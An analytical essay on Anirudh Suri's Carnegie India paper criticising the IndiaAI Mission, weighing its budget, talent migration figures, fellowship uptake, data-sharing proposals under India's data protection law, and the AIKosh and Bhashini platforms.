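# Anirudh Suri's Carnegie India paper on India's gaps in AI talent, data and research

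## The paper's argument and the programme it criticises

The IndiaAI Mission is India's national AI programme, run by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, about $1.3 billion (a crore is 10 million). On 24 February 2025, Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published Anirudh Suri's critical assessment of the programme, *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (2025). Suri argues that the government pursued computing hardware and gave too little attention and money to talent, data and research, which India also needs to become a leading AI power. His analysis covers developments up to 6 February 2025, so his forecasts can now be compared with nearly two years of the Mission's work.

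Suri is a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India and managing partner of India Internet Fund, a venture capital fund that works in India and the United States. He lists earlier jobs with the Government of India, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs. His venture capital work is relevant when weighing his advice, because several of his recommendations would help funds like his. He wants companies and ministries to open their data to start-ups, professors to found companies, and engineers in the Indian research centres of multinationals to leave, raise money and do the same. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but he tends to assume, as one would expect of an investor in start-ups, that start-ups are how research turns into national benefit.

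Suri also later hosted *AI Futures*, a podcast series he produced with MeitY for the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. That partnership is a reason to read his later remarks on the Mission as those of someone working with the ministry in charge of it, but it can't have softened the paper, which he had published a year earlier. In one episode, he and Mausam, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, discussed why India supplies so much of the world's AI talent and so little of its research.

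### The Mission's seven pillars

The Cabinet gave the Mission seven pillars, which PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* describes. Each pillar's budget became public only on 4 December 2024, when a minister gave the breakdown to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, as Agrawal reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* (2024). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave the full figures later that month in an answer to the upper house, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The last column of the table matches each pillar with the nearest item on Suri's list of what an AI power needs.

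| Official pillar | Purpose | Rs crore | Share | Nearest element in Suri's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Computing power for start-ups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | Computing infrastructure |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Algorithms, perhaps R&D |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Capital |
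| FutureSkills | AI courses, fellowships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% | Talent |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% | Applications |
| Datasets Platform | One site for non-personal datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% | Data |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | None |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% | |

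Suri writes that the Mission has a plan across seven elements of the "AI stack", the layers of resources that a working AI system needs. These are computing infrastructure, data, talent, research and development (R&D), capital, algorithms and applications. The Mission also has seven official pillars, but they only partly match his elements. For his definition of the stack, he refers readers to the final report of the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The relevant chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, has six layers: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Suri drops integration and adds research and capital. The commission's members support him on one point, as they ranked talent as the most essential layer, reasoning that people create and manage all the others.

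Suri writes about what the Mission neglects, but his list has no counterpart to the safety pillar, which has the least funding. By December 2024 MeitY had chosen eight projects for that pillar, on subjects such as machine unlearning (removing what a trained model learned from particular data), bias, privacy and algorithm auditing. A year later the number was 13, according to a government press backgrounder, PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), and the Mission had also invited institutions to join an IndiaAI Safety Institute.

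Suri says very little about AI safety. In one sentence of his last recommendation on research, he asks India to work with friendly countries against "the unethical use of AI" and towards a consensus on guardrails. He also discusses the related subjects of privacy and consent in data sharing, the risk of job losses and India's part in setting technical standards, but not how India should test powerful models or what it should do if one proved dangerous. This is mostly a matter of scope, since he is writing about competitiveness, and the American stack has no safety layer either. But he presents his seven elements as the Mission's own plan and never mentions its safety pillar, so readers who know the Mission only through him would not learn that it has one.

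### The argument in premises

Put as a chain of premises, Suri's case runs like this:

1. India aims to become a global leader in AI.
2. Compute (the capacity to train and run AI models) is not enough for leadership, which also takes strength in talent, data and research.
3. The Mission has in practice pursued compute and, to some extent, models for Indian languages.
4. Therefore India is likely to fall short of its aim unless it fills the gaps in talent, data and research.

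The conclusion follows well enough, provided that "leader" means the same thing at the top of the list as it does further down.

Suri writes that India "rightly placed emphasis on the AI compute dimension first", because so much of the world's capacity to make advanced chips is in Taiwan, which is under threat of a Chinese invasion. He also counts weak computing infrastructure among the obstacles to Indian research. He objects instead to what happened to talent, data and research in the meantime.

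The planned budget partly supports Suri's argument. Skills and data together were to get 10.4% of the money, against 44% for compute. Research's share depends on how one classifies the Innovation Centre, which was to build foundation models. If that counts as research, the three "missing pieces" were to get about 29% between them, and the charge of neglect is weaker. If it counts as the language-model work that Suri agrees India has pursued, research has no pillar. Suri leaves the centre out of his account of research money and does not discuss the choice, though it affects how well the budget supports his case. Budget shares are also a crude measure of attention, because 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that do AI's heavy calculation, cost far more than a fellowship scheme or a website of datasets, whatever priority a government gives each.

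Suri was also assessing the Mission at an early stage. In December 2024 MeitY could report 19 bids to supply computing, a feature list for the data platform and several rounds of consultation on how to build models. No pillar had got far, and starting a five-year programme with its most expensive purchase does not mean abandoning the rest. But evidence from a year later is close to the picture Suri drew. In February 2026 analysts at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, concluded from the budget papers that much of the Mission's spending so far seemed to be on compute subsidies, with over 85% of the subsidy going to Indian generative AI models. The other pillars did not seem to be getting much funding.

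### What India means by leading

The government wants India to lead in AI. On the day of the Cabinet's approval, Prime Minister Narendra Modi wrote of India's journey "towards becoming a global leader in AI innovation". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave parliament the same aim in December 2024, in *IndiaAI Mission* (2024). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, rejected the International Monetary Fund's placing of India in a second group of AI countries and claimed it was already "clearly in the first group", according to Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw says India 'clearly in the first group' of AI powers* (2026).

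Officials are much less clear about what they mean by leading. MeitY's answer to parliament opens with "AI for All", the government's slogan for spreading the benefits of AI across society, then moves on to global leadership without mentioning that the two might compete for money. At Davos, Vaishnaw cited as evidence Stanford University rankings that put India in the top three on AI penetration, preparedness and talent, as Outlook Business reported in *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF's 'Second-Tier' AI Country Remark on India*. Penetration and preparedness concern the use of AI, so a country can score well on both without inventing much. The December 2025 backgrounder includes a plan for India's informal workers that aims to make India "a global leader in inclusive AI deployment" by 2035, a goal the country could conceivably reach using foreign models.

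Suri has a more demanding aim. He wants India to produce "AI innovations for the world" and to lead in cutting-edge research as well as in applications for Indian needs. His opening premise is true of several different aims, but his claim that India must have world-class researchers is convincing only for the hardest of them. Someone who thinks India should lead in applying AI can accept every fact in the paper and still doubt that India needs all three missing pieces.

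### "AI for All" and "Competitiveness in AI"

Suri takes the phrase "AI for All" from a 2021 document on responsible AI by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. He wants to keep "AI for All" and add a strategy of "Competitiveness in AI", which he calls a fundamental change in approach. His main reason is that data, capital, talent and research are gathering in a few firms and even fewer countries, and a country that cannot compete will end up with a minor role. He warns of a "Second Great Divergence" between nations that have AI and nations that don't. He argues that with its own talent, data and research, India could build models and applications, and its entrepreneurs could build valuable companies on them. His precedent is DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose open-source model R1 alarmed the American AI industry in January 2025. He attributes its success partly to China's long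 attention to talent and research.

Two other Indian writers, Kapoor and Doda, have since made the point about concentration in economic terms. They argue that AI is spreading faster than ownership of it, and that the United States and China are the ones accumulating the compute, capital and research depth that capture most of the rents, meaning the profits that come from owning something scarce. Saran makes a different objection in *India's AI Moment* (2026). He argues that the major powers are turning AI towards science and national security while India settles into being a place where people apply it, and that India's vision has to widen beyond inclusion and productivity.

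The case for prioritising diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use, begins with money. The Mission has about $1.2 billion for five years, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $91 billion in capital investments in 2025; both figures come from the Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get* (2026). At that rate Alphabet spends the equivalent of the Mission's whole budget in about five days. The government's own economists reach the same conclusion in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the AI chapter of their annual review, the Economic Survey 2025-26. They write that a few firms control the frontier, export restrictions limit access to the best processors, and closing the gap would come at "prohibitive fiscal costs". They would rather spend scarce money on AI systems for particular sectors of the Indian economy. They also think that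 rich countries' way of developing AI is becoming unsustainable, but the argument from cost does not depend on this, because India may be unable to afford the race even if it pays off for those who can.

Vaishnaw also argued at Davos that "ROI doesn't come from creating a very large model", as NE Herald reported in *'Second group no chance'* (2026). He said that models with 20 or 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) could do 95% of the work. Such models are small by frontier standards. The 95% figure is a minister's estimate, made while he was defending his country's rank, and it concerns the work that AI does now. Vinay Kwatra, India's ambassador to the United States, made a related argument about demand to technology executives in Seattle in September 2026. He said that a small grocer will pay Rs 300 a month for AI only if it produces a useful result,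 and that the money to develop AI will come only where such results exist (IANS, 2026).

Takshashila's analysts probably give the best version of the case, because they explain what India should build instead of a frontier model. India has many farmers, patients and pupils, but they can pay little, so companies chasing revenue will not build for them. An app that identifies a crop pest from a photograph needs a specialised model trained on local soils, weather and diseases, and a small language model so the farmer can talk to it in her own language. Open-source models are less capable than the best proprietary ones, but that hardly matters for most such uses. On this view, sovereignty means being free to choose among American, open-source and Indian models, and does not require an Indian firm at the frontier.

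None of these people was answering Suri, but he could reply most simply that he asked for competitiveness alongside "AI for All", and conceded that Indian firms cannot compete on level terms in foundation models in the short term. He could also point out that the diffusion camp needs much of what he asks for. Takshashila's analysts name data as the bottleneck for the farm and health applications they favour. The government's economists count domestic data and human capital among India's strengths, and warn that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", a line Outlook Business quoted in *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. The comparison with Alphabet arguably supports him too, because it is a much stronger argument against trying to win on compute, where the Mission put 44% of its money, than against investing in datasets and doctoral students.

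The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) has published a proposal for a middle course, a "hybrid, tiered approach" that balances strategic autonomy against adaptation to what already exists. It includes public-private partnerships, open-source collaboration and a gradual build-up of Indian capability. Suri could accept most of it.

His replies are weakest on elite research. A pest-identification app needs good data and competent engineers, but it is not obvious that it needs people who publish at the frontier. To justify training such people, Suri has to rely on the argument about ownership and the profits that go with it. He proposes twenty-five to thirty universities to train top researchers and four to six well-funded research centres, but he does not estimate what competing would cost India or what it would earn.

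## Talent: training, keeping and attracting AI researchers

Suri sorts people who work in AI into three tiers. The top tier, which includes data scientists, does cutting-edge research. The middle tier consists of domain experts and application developers, and the low tier consists of project managers and implementers. He writes that an AI power needs all three, in a mix that depends on its strategy, so a strategy of applying AI would call for fewer researchers and more developers.

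He then names four problems with India's supply:

1. India is short of AI workers overall, as most countries are.
2. Its best researchers move abroad.
3. Employers complain that many engineering graduates are not ready for work, and AI may soon outdo these graduates at basic coding.
4. India has mostly low-tier talent.

For the middle and low tiers, Suri relies on data from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. India has the second-largest developer community on GitHub, and he cites a forecast that it will pass the American one by 2028. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that AI hiring in India is growing by about 33% a year, but that figure, like the rankings Vaishnaw cited at Davos, does not measure research.

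Suri's sharpest criticism is that official strategy documents "simply recommend increasing the number and type of AI courses" and do not address why top researchers leave India or how to reverse the flow. His own explanation is also brief. He says top researchers gather where they find other researchers, companies and funders, and his recommendations imply that pay and equipment matter too. He doesn't rank these causes, so it remains unclear whether the government should spend first on salaries or on GPUs.

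### What the MacroPolo figures can show

Suri's main evidence on migration is *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a former think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo counted researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. That label seems to come from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. But that rate is a share of submitted papers, and most people who work in AI never submit one. MacroPolo counted researchers as Indian if they took their first degree in India, and recorded where they worked.

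The tracker covers a much narrower group than Suri's top tier. A data scientist at a Mumbai bank belongs in his top tier but would not appear in the tracker without a NeurIPS paper.

In 2019, according to MacroPolo, nearly all the Indian researchers worked abroad. The government's AI portal, IndiaAI, reported that 12% of the world's top AI researchers had taken their first degrees in India, second only to the United States, and that none of them worked in India. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* gave the number as "almost none". The 12% must refer to a smaller elite, because China produced 29% of the wider top tier that year, so India could not have come second with 12%. The claim that none worked in India may therefore describe very few people.

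By the December 2022 conference, one-fifth of the Indian researchers were working in India. Suri takes this as proof that India can keep top talent, though with difficulty.

The figure may be imprecise, because MacroPolo's analysts warn in *Regional Dives* that regional and national samples can be quite small, with fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East. Suppose, for illustration, that the Indian sample had 50 people in each year. If ten of them worked in India in 2022, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 11% to 33%. If none did in 2019, the true share that year could have been as high as 7%. Even a sample of 50 would therefore point to a real rise, but the size of that rise would be very uncertain. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because co-authors often work together and one productive laboratory could skew the result.

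The rise also does not show that Indian policy worked. During those years, which included the pandemic, the share of top researchers worldwide who worked outside their home countries fell by 13 percentage points, to 42%. MacroPolo also found that India had declined relative to other countries as a source of top researchers, which Suri does not mention. India was therefore keeping a larger share of a relatively smaller group. MacroPolo has since closed, and its last figures are now four years old.

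Suri notes that India's future researchers typically go abroad for graduate study. MacroPolo found that the vast majority of foreign AI researchers who complete a doctorate in the United States stay there. If so, India's best chance to keep its researchers comes before the doctorate, and more undergraduate courses will do little to keep them unless India also offers good doctoral places.

### The eight recommendations

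Five of Suri's recommendations concern the wider workforce. He wants 25 to 30 technology companies to train Indians in AI, as Microsoft has promised to do for 10 million people over five years. If every company matched Microsoft, they would train at least 250 million people, so he presumably cares more about involving many companies than about reaching that total. He asks IT services firms to set aggressive retraining targets, and colleges to plan courses with industry. He wants schools to teach AI, and universities to produce AI product managers, designers and ethicists as well as engineers. He also wants India to use AI to make workers more productive without replacing them, because India has a surplus of labour while Western countries have a shortage.

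Suri's sixth recommendation is a plan covering all three tiers. The seventh, which is the most detailed, concerns top-tier research. He wants 25 to 30 universities to train researchers, and four to six centres of excellence to offer "globally competitive salaries" and world-class equipment, partly to draw Indians back from the United States and Europe. His model for keeping talent is the AI laboratory that Facebook opened in Paris a decade earlier.

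MacroPolo's regional findings give this some support. France and Germany became notably better at keeping their researchers between 2019 and 2022, and one university, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, seems to be a main reason South Korea has kept its own. The South Korean example favours concentrating money on a few institutions. But outside academia, most of Europe's top researchers work for American companies with European offices. A Facebook laboratory in Bengaluru might keep researchers in India, but an American company would own their work, and Suri's case for elite research depends on Indian ownership.

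Suri's remaining recommendation is a visa policy to attract scientists and engineers from South, Southeast and Central Asia, Eastern Europe, Africa and the Middle East. He cites two precedents, but neither fits well. India's G20 talent visa, announced in December 2024, is for scholars from G20 countries, which include none of India's South Asian neighbours. The American International Entrepreneur Rule is for people starting businesses, so it is a better model for attracting founders than researchers. India would also face nearby competition from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which MacroPolo found were becoming more attractive to top researchers. Suri says openly that India would benefit from brain drain in other countries, though he wants to stop India's own.

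Suri is less clear about India's own emigrants. He wants the country to "continue exporting talent" while retaining more of it, but doesn't explain how. The two aims conflict directly only if the supply is fixed. Suppose India produces 100 top researchers, keeps 20 and exports 80. It could keep 40 by persuading another 20 to stay, which would cut exports to 60, or by producing 200 and keeping the same share, which would raise exports to 160. Emigrants can also bring back training from abroad, though the American doctorate figures suggest that most don't return. Exporting lower-tier workers looks easier because India has more of them, but Suri also says that India is short of AI workers overall.

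### How many places the Mission has filled

The Mission's skills pillar aims to support 500 PhD scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau wrote that the government "is supporting" this many students, but the figures were targets. In July a minister told the Lok Sabha that the Mission had awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). That is about 5% of the 13,500 planned.

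Sachdeva, a research intern at the Indian policy institute IMPRI, uses the fellowship portal to break the awards down by level. The table's last column matches each level with Suri's tiers.

| Level | Target | Awarded | Share filled | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 500 | 228 | 45.6% | Top |
| Postgraduate | 5,000 | 145 | 2.9% | Middle, some top |
| Undergraduate | 8,000 | 288 | 3.6% | Middle |

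These rows add up to 661, while Sachdeva gives a total of 680. Dual-degree students, who can also apply, may account for the difference. She concludes that the Mission is still far from producing deep AI talent. Her figures can also be read more favorably, because the doctoral awards, which matter most for research, are nearly half filled, while the others have barely begun. That is the right order given Suri's priorities. The scale is still small, since all 500 doctoral places, shared equally among his 25 to 30 universities, would give each one at most 20 students.

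The programme as a whole is growing too slowly to meet its targets. Storyboard18 reported that it made just over 200 awards in its first year. If it keeps adding fellows at the rate it has since then, it will have roughly 1,700 when the Mission's five years end in March 2029, about an eighth of the target.

A new round of the IndiaAI Fellowship is open until 15 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is IndiaAI Fellowship?* (2026). Undergraduates get Rs 1 lakh (Rs 100,000) and postgraduates Rs 2 lakh, and fellows can get another Rs 1 lakh to attend an international conference. Undergraduate applicants must be in their final year, have taken at least three AI courses and be doing an AI project. The fellowship helps students with a project and might draw a few into research, but it doesn't train researchers the way a funded doctorate does.

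Sachdeva objects that only students at the 50 top-ranked institutions can apply. That can't be true of every award, because the fellows come from 178 institutions. Suri would probably want such a rule for doctorates, since he proposes concentrating research training in even fewer universities. By contrast, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised in January 2026 to provide AI infrastructure and courses in 500 universities, and said that more than 5 lakh students had already acquired AI skills, as reported by Athrady (2026) in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*.

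Basic training reaches the most people. The Mission has approved 543 data and AI labs at industrial training institutes and polytechnics in smaller cities, to teach skills such as labelling and curating data. Its first courses in these two skills had 5,544 registrations and led to 1,249 certificates, according to Sachdeva. Other government schemes have reached far more people. Lokmat Times reported that 3.2 lakh people had enrolled or trained in AI and big data by December 2025 through FutureSkills PRIME, MeitY's retraining programme for IT workers. PMKVY, a national skills scheme, had enrolled 53,449 people for AI-related jobs by June 2026 and certified 25,466 of them, according to Business Standard's *No AI skills gap assessment; 47.6% of PMKVY's AI candidates certified* (2026).

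All this fits Suri's complaint that officials respond to the talent problem by offering courses. It also exposes a weakness in his first premise about talent, that there is an overall shortage. As of August 2026 the government had not assessed the AI skills gap, so neither he nor the ministries could say from official figures how many people India needs in each tier.

### Why researchers leave, and whether they are coming back

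Suri addressed research talent both before and after the paper. The *Hindustan Times* published his article "Winning the AI race with research talent" in November 2024. In March 2026, on the Carnegie podcast *Grand Tamasha*, he discussed India's attempts to marshal its scientific talent, its elusive "DeepSeek moment" and the effect of AI on its services industry.

In September 2025, between the article and the podcast, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. Indians hold more than 70% of these visas, according to Kapoor and Saad. They accept that stopping the brain drain matters in the AI race but argue that keeping talent at home won't solve India's AI problems by itself. The economist Shamika Ravi, who moved back to India in 2005 to help build a business school, urged Indian researchers not to be discouraged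 by the news, but admitted that the journey in India "is hard for academics and researchers" (Business Today, 2025). Her remark suggests that researchers leave partly because of working conditions in India, which the visa fee does not improve.

The newest migration figures cover technology workers in general. Xpheno, a staffing firm, counted 9,800 who returned to India from the United States in 2024 and 15,100 in 2025, according to Business Standard's *More Indian techies returning from US due to bleak job mkt*. By June 2026 another 7,300 had returned, but 9,100 had left India for the United States. A weak American job market partly explains the rise in returns, which began before the new fee.

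Many of those who return work for foreign companies. Tabla, citing Xpheno's research, reported that India's 125 leading global capability centres, where multinationals do technical and support work, hired about 2,800 experienced people from the United States in a year. Xpheno's co-founder said Indian employers don't value returnees more highly unless they have special data skills or AI expertise.

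Evidence on whether AI researchers are returning to India is mostly anecdotal. Anadkat returned in June 2026 to start a company after nearly four years at OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Former OpenAI executive returns to India* (2026). Experts told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that a large-scale return would be hard to achieve.

The government now has its own scheme outside the Mission, the Prime Minister Research Chair, which will bring at least 120 researchers of Indian origin back from abroad over five years, in 13 fields that include AI. *PM Research Chair* (Chettri, 2026) reports that the scheme had drawn 3,600 applications by August 2026. The scheme is close to what Suri asked for, and the applications suggest that many people will at least consider returning. But if the fields shared the 120 places equally, AI would get about nine.

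The pay can also be judged against Suri's standard of "globally competitive salaries". The Ministry of Education offers its most senior recruits Rs 40 to 60 lakh a year, plus Rs 15 lakh for housing and medical costs. The PIE News puts the top salary at about £52,000, which is far below what leading AI companies pay, even allowing for India's lower cost of living. The research grants, of up to Rs 5 crore, may be a stronger attraction for scientists who want to run a laboratory. Senior chairs require at least ten years' experience outside India after the doctorate, so researchers who have worked only in India cannot apply.

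## Data: who holds it and who should open it

Suri thinks data will probably be AI's toughest problem. He writes that Indian start-ups and researchers can't get good Indian data in the quantities they need, and he gives four reasons. Google, Meta and Microsoft hold most of the data Indians create online, and other firms either can't get it or would have to pay brokers heavily for it. Indian firms have little data that those three lack. The data India does collect, such as port and toll records, sits in separate systems, and much of it is badly labelled or out of date. The Mission also relies too heavily on the government to fix these problems with its own platform.

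Suri's example is Sarvam, a well-funded Indian start-up that builds language models. It had to train them on synthetic data, which other AI models generate, because it couldn't find enough real data. This is good evidence of a shortage of Indian-language text, but weaker evidence for the rest of his case, since data such as port records would not have helped Sarvam's models learn to write Marathi. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan was still making a related complaint in November 2026. He said that India, which exported raw cotton and imported cloth as a colony, now exports data and imports intelligence, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026).

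Nine months before Suri's paper, Nandi and Yadav (2024) of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a Delhi think tank, described the problem differently. In *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*, they argue that India has plenty of data but too few local datasets with good labels and common formats. They say start-ups don't fill this gap because building a dataset from scratch is slow and expensive, and venture capital firms rarely wait that long. Start-ups instead build on existing models that may not suit India. Suri, a venture capitalist, doesn't mention this problem, though it is a strong reason for public spending on data.

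### Six recommendations

Suri asks India to:

1. Find rules and market incentives that would open up the data of Indian telecom, shopping, delivery and payments companies, such as Jio, Flipkart, Swiggy and PhonePe.
2. Encourage several marketplaces for data that doesn't identify anyone, like those that Amazon Web Services and Snowflake run in the United States.
3. Open the records of government departments, including farm surveys, toll payments, flights and health data.
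4. Improve the government's existing data platforms, and appoint a chief data officer for India to find useful datasets and raise their quality.
5. Gather far more speech and text in Indian languages, from telecom networks and from old radio, television and newspaper archives.
6. Build data exchanges on the model of India's digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as the payments network UPI), with people's consent as part of the design.

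None of these would open the data that Google and Meta hold, the first problem he lists. Suri proposes to compensate with Indian data that those companies don't have. But PhonePe values its records partly because its rivals lack them, and he doesn't say whether the government should pay the company to share them or compel it to. He hopes for a wave of innovation like the one UPI brought to finance, but UPI opened a payment service to many apps, which is a much smaller demand on a company than handing over its customers' histories.

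The government's own platform doesn't pay companies for data either. In March 2025, a minister told parliament that AIKosh, the Mission's dataset-sharing site, exists to give access to non-personal data and would have no purchasers, according to MeitY's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025). Any marketplace where firms could sell data would have to develop elsewhere.

Suri also wants unique data to give Indian firms an edge over global platforms, but this conflicts with his wish to make data a "digital commons" on which entrepreneurs can build. Google can use an open commons too, and he notes that the big companies can already scrape any Indian-language text that is online. India could keep an edge only by restricting who may use the data, which he doesn't propose. This conflict undermines his strategy for competitiveness, though not the case for better AI services.

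Ministries already have chief data officers who contribute to the government's older open data portal, which hosts more than 12,000 datasets, according to Legacy IAS's *Govt. launches AI Kosha repository of data to build models and tools*. Suri complains that the existing platforms lack regular updates and standard formats. If the ministries' own officers haven't fixed this, the national chief data officer he proposes would need the power to make ministries cooperate, and he doesn't say where that power would come from. The February 2025 budget also set a target of 20 "AI Curation Units" in central ministries to prepare non-personal datasets, according to CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget*. Suri cites that budget on research centres but doesn't mention the units.

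### Payment records under the data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 makes Suri's first recommendation much harder to carry out than it looks. For example, a start-up might ask PhonePe for three years of small shopkeepers' payment records to train a model that judges whether they can repay a loan.

The Act's definition of processing, reproduced in One Law Street's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, includes both sharing and use, so it covers handing over data and training AI on it. TaxGuru explains that consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and that it covers only the purpose stated in the company's notice. In *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023*, the law firm Nishith Desai Associates doubts that a broad purpose such as "providing service" would be specific enough. Companies must also erase data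 once they have met the purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, sees little room for secondary uses.

A shopkeeper who let PhonePe process a payment has therefore not agreed to let it use the data to train a credit model. PhonePe would have to send a new notice naming this purpose and get clear consent, and it probably couldn't deny the payment service to shopkeepers who refused. The records also include data about the shop's customers, so PhonePe would need their consent too, or would have to remove their identities. Shopkeepers who agreed might differ from those who refused, which would skew the model. Those who agreed could also withdraw their consent later, and removing their data from a trained model would require machine unlearning, which is still a research problem.

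The alternative is to anonymise the records. Deleting names and phone numbers is easy, but the remaining amounts, times and places could still identify a shop to anyone who knew its business. District totals would be much safer but almost useless for judging a single borrower. Suri asks for sharing under privacy and anonymity norms but does not say how much detail to remove. Telecom speech, which he also wants to use, is even harder to anonymise, because a voice can identify its speaker and a transcript loses the pronunciation that a speech model has to learn.

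The Act exempts most publicly available personal data, but this exemption doesn't cover payment records, and it helps global companies as much as Indian ones. The Act also exempts some research and statistical work, though a commercial credit model probably wouldn't qualify.

India is bringing the law into force in stages. On 13 November 2026, the government put into effect the rules for registering consent managers, licensed companies through which people will be able to give, track and withdraw consent across many apps. Consent managers answer to the individual, unlike the consent tools that websites install for themselves, and are the closest thing so far to the consent-based design that Suri wants. The duties on notices and the penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

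Companies apply to the Data Protection Board, which still had no chairperson or members on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Even a fully staffed Board will only be able to investigate and fine, not issue guidance, so PhonePe couldn't count on an advance ruling on its notice. Suri couldn't have known about these delays, but the Act already limited the purposes data could be used for. He calls the Act commendable without asking how it would affect the data he wants to open.

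*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank NatStrat, proposes to unlock data through DEPA, an electronic consent system in which each consent states a purpose and a duration, leaves a record for auditors and can be revoked by the person who gave it. Independent certifiers would audit AI models, and a non-profit company with a strong chief executive would run the national effort. The plan is clearer about who would do what than Suri's sixth recommendation, but no clearer about anonymisation. It says DEPA will make aggregate data safe for training but doesn't explain how. The experts NatStrat consulted included a co-founder of iSPIRT, the foundation that conceived India Stack, the set of digital systems that includes DEPA.

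### AIKosh and the doubts about a government platform

Suri expects a single government-managed platform to suffer from gaps, missing labels and bad data. Yet most of his remedies depend on the government to open its records, appoint the data officer and write the rules for everyone else. These positions are partly compatible, because only departments can release the data they hold, while private firms may be better at cleaning, combining and selling it. But most of the faults he predicts begin in the departments, so a private marketplace for toll records would start with the same poor records.

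The official plan was also less centralised than his criticism suggests. Nandi and Yadav say the government's expert group recommended a federated platform, which would connect data from many ministries through common standards. They add that the platform needs clear rules on governance and security, and a national data management office. In May 2026 Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, described India's digital systems in a similar way, saying that the government builds some layers and private firms build others (Singh and Garg, *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, 2026).

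AIKosh opened on 6 March 2025, ten days after the paper came out. Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, gives these figures for its growth:

| | March 2025 | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 300+ | 5,500 | 13,970 |
| Models | 80+ | 251 | 329 |
| Registered users | not given | 11,000 | 26,951 |
| Downloads | not given | 26,000 | 55,706 |

The supply of data has grown faster than its use. Between December and August the number of datasets rose about two and a half times while downloads roughly doubled, so the average fell from 4.7 downloads per dataset to 4.0. Registered users have made an average of about two downloads each. Download counts are a crude measure, because one laboratory that trains a good model on one dataset matters more than a thousand downloads that nobody uses. Sachdeva writes that Sarvam and BharatGen, a publicly backed model-building project, have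 used AIKosh data for their models, but she says that the ministry set no targets and that there are no figures on whether the datasets were useful. The platform has grown far more than a sceptic might have expected, but nobody has shown that Suri was wrong about quality.

Public bodies have promised to share more of the records Suri wanted. India's medical research council has agreed to contribute health datasets, Tech Observer reported. The ministry for traditional medicine agreed in July 2026 to supply anonymised research data, in a two-year deal with no financial commitment, according to ANI's *IndiaAI, Ayush Ministry Partner for AI in Traditional Healthcare* (2026). In August the Mission signed an agreement with the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and the government's e-governance division to develop AI alongside systems for consent-based data sharing (CDPI, 2026). This agreement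 is close to his sixth recommendation, but it has not yet produced a working data exchange.

The statistics office has gone further by letting people's own AI tools query 21 of its statistical products directly, according to PIB. In November 2026 the Cabinet approved Rs 4,371 crore to modernise official data collection, about 22 times the Mission's budget for datasets (Business Standard, *Cabinet approves ₹4,371 crore to overhaul India's data collection system*, 2026). The benefit to AI would be indirect, but Suri lists farm and consumption surveys among the data he wants opened, and better surveys would be more useful to people who train models on them.

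### Bhashini and the next rupee

The government also collects Indian-language data itself. Bhashini, its translation and speech system, has run since July 2022. By February 2026 it supported more than 36 languages and had over 350 AI models and 450 active customers, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). Suri thought it was progressing well and cited 100 million inferences, or single uses of a model, in September 2024. Bhashini reportedly received about 2.5 billion requests from other software in 2026. If that covers the first seven months of the year, the average is about 350 million a month, though requests and inferences may not be equivalent.

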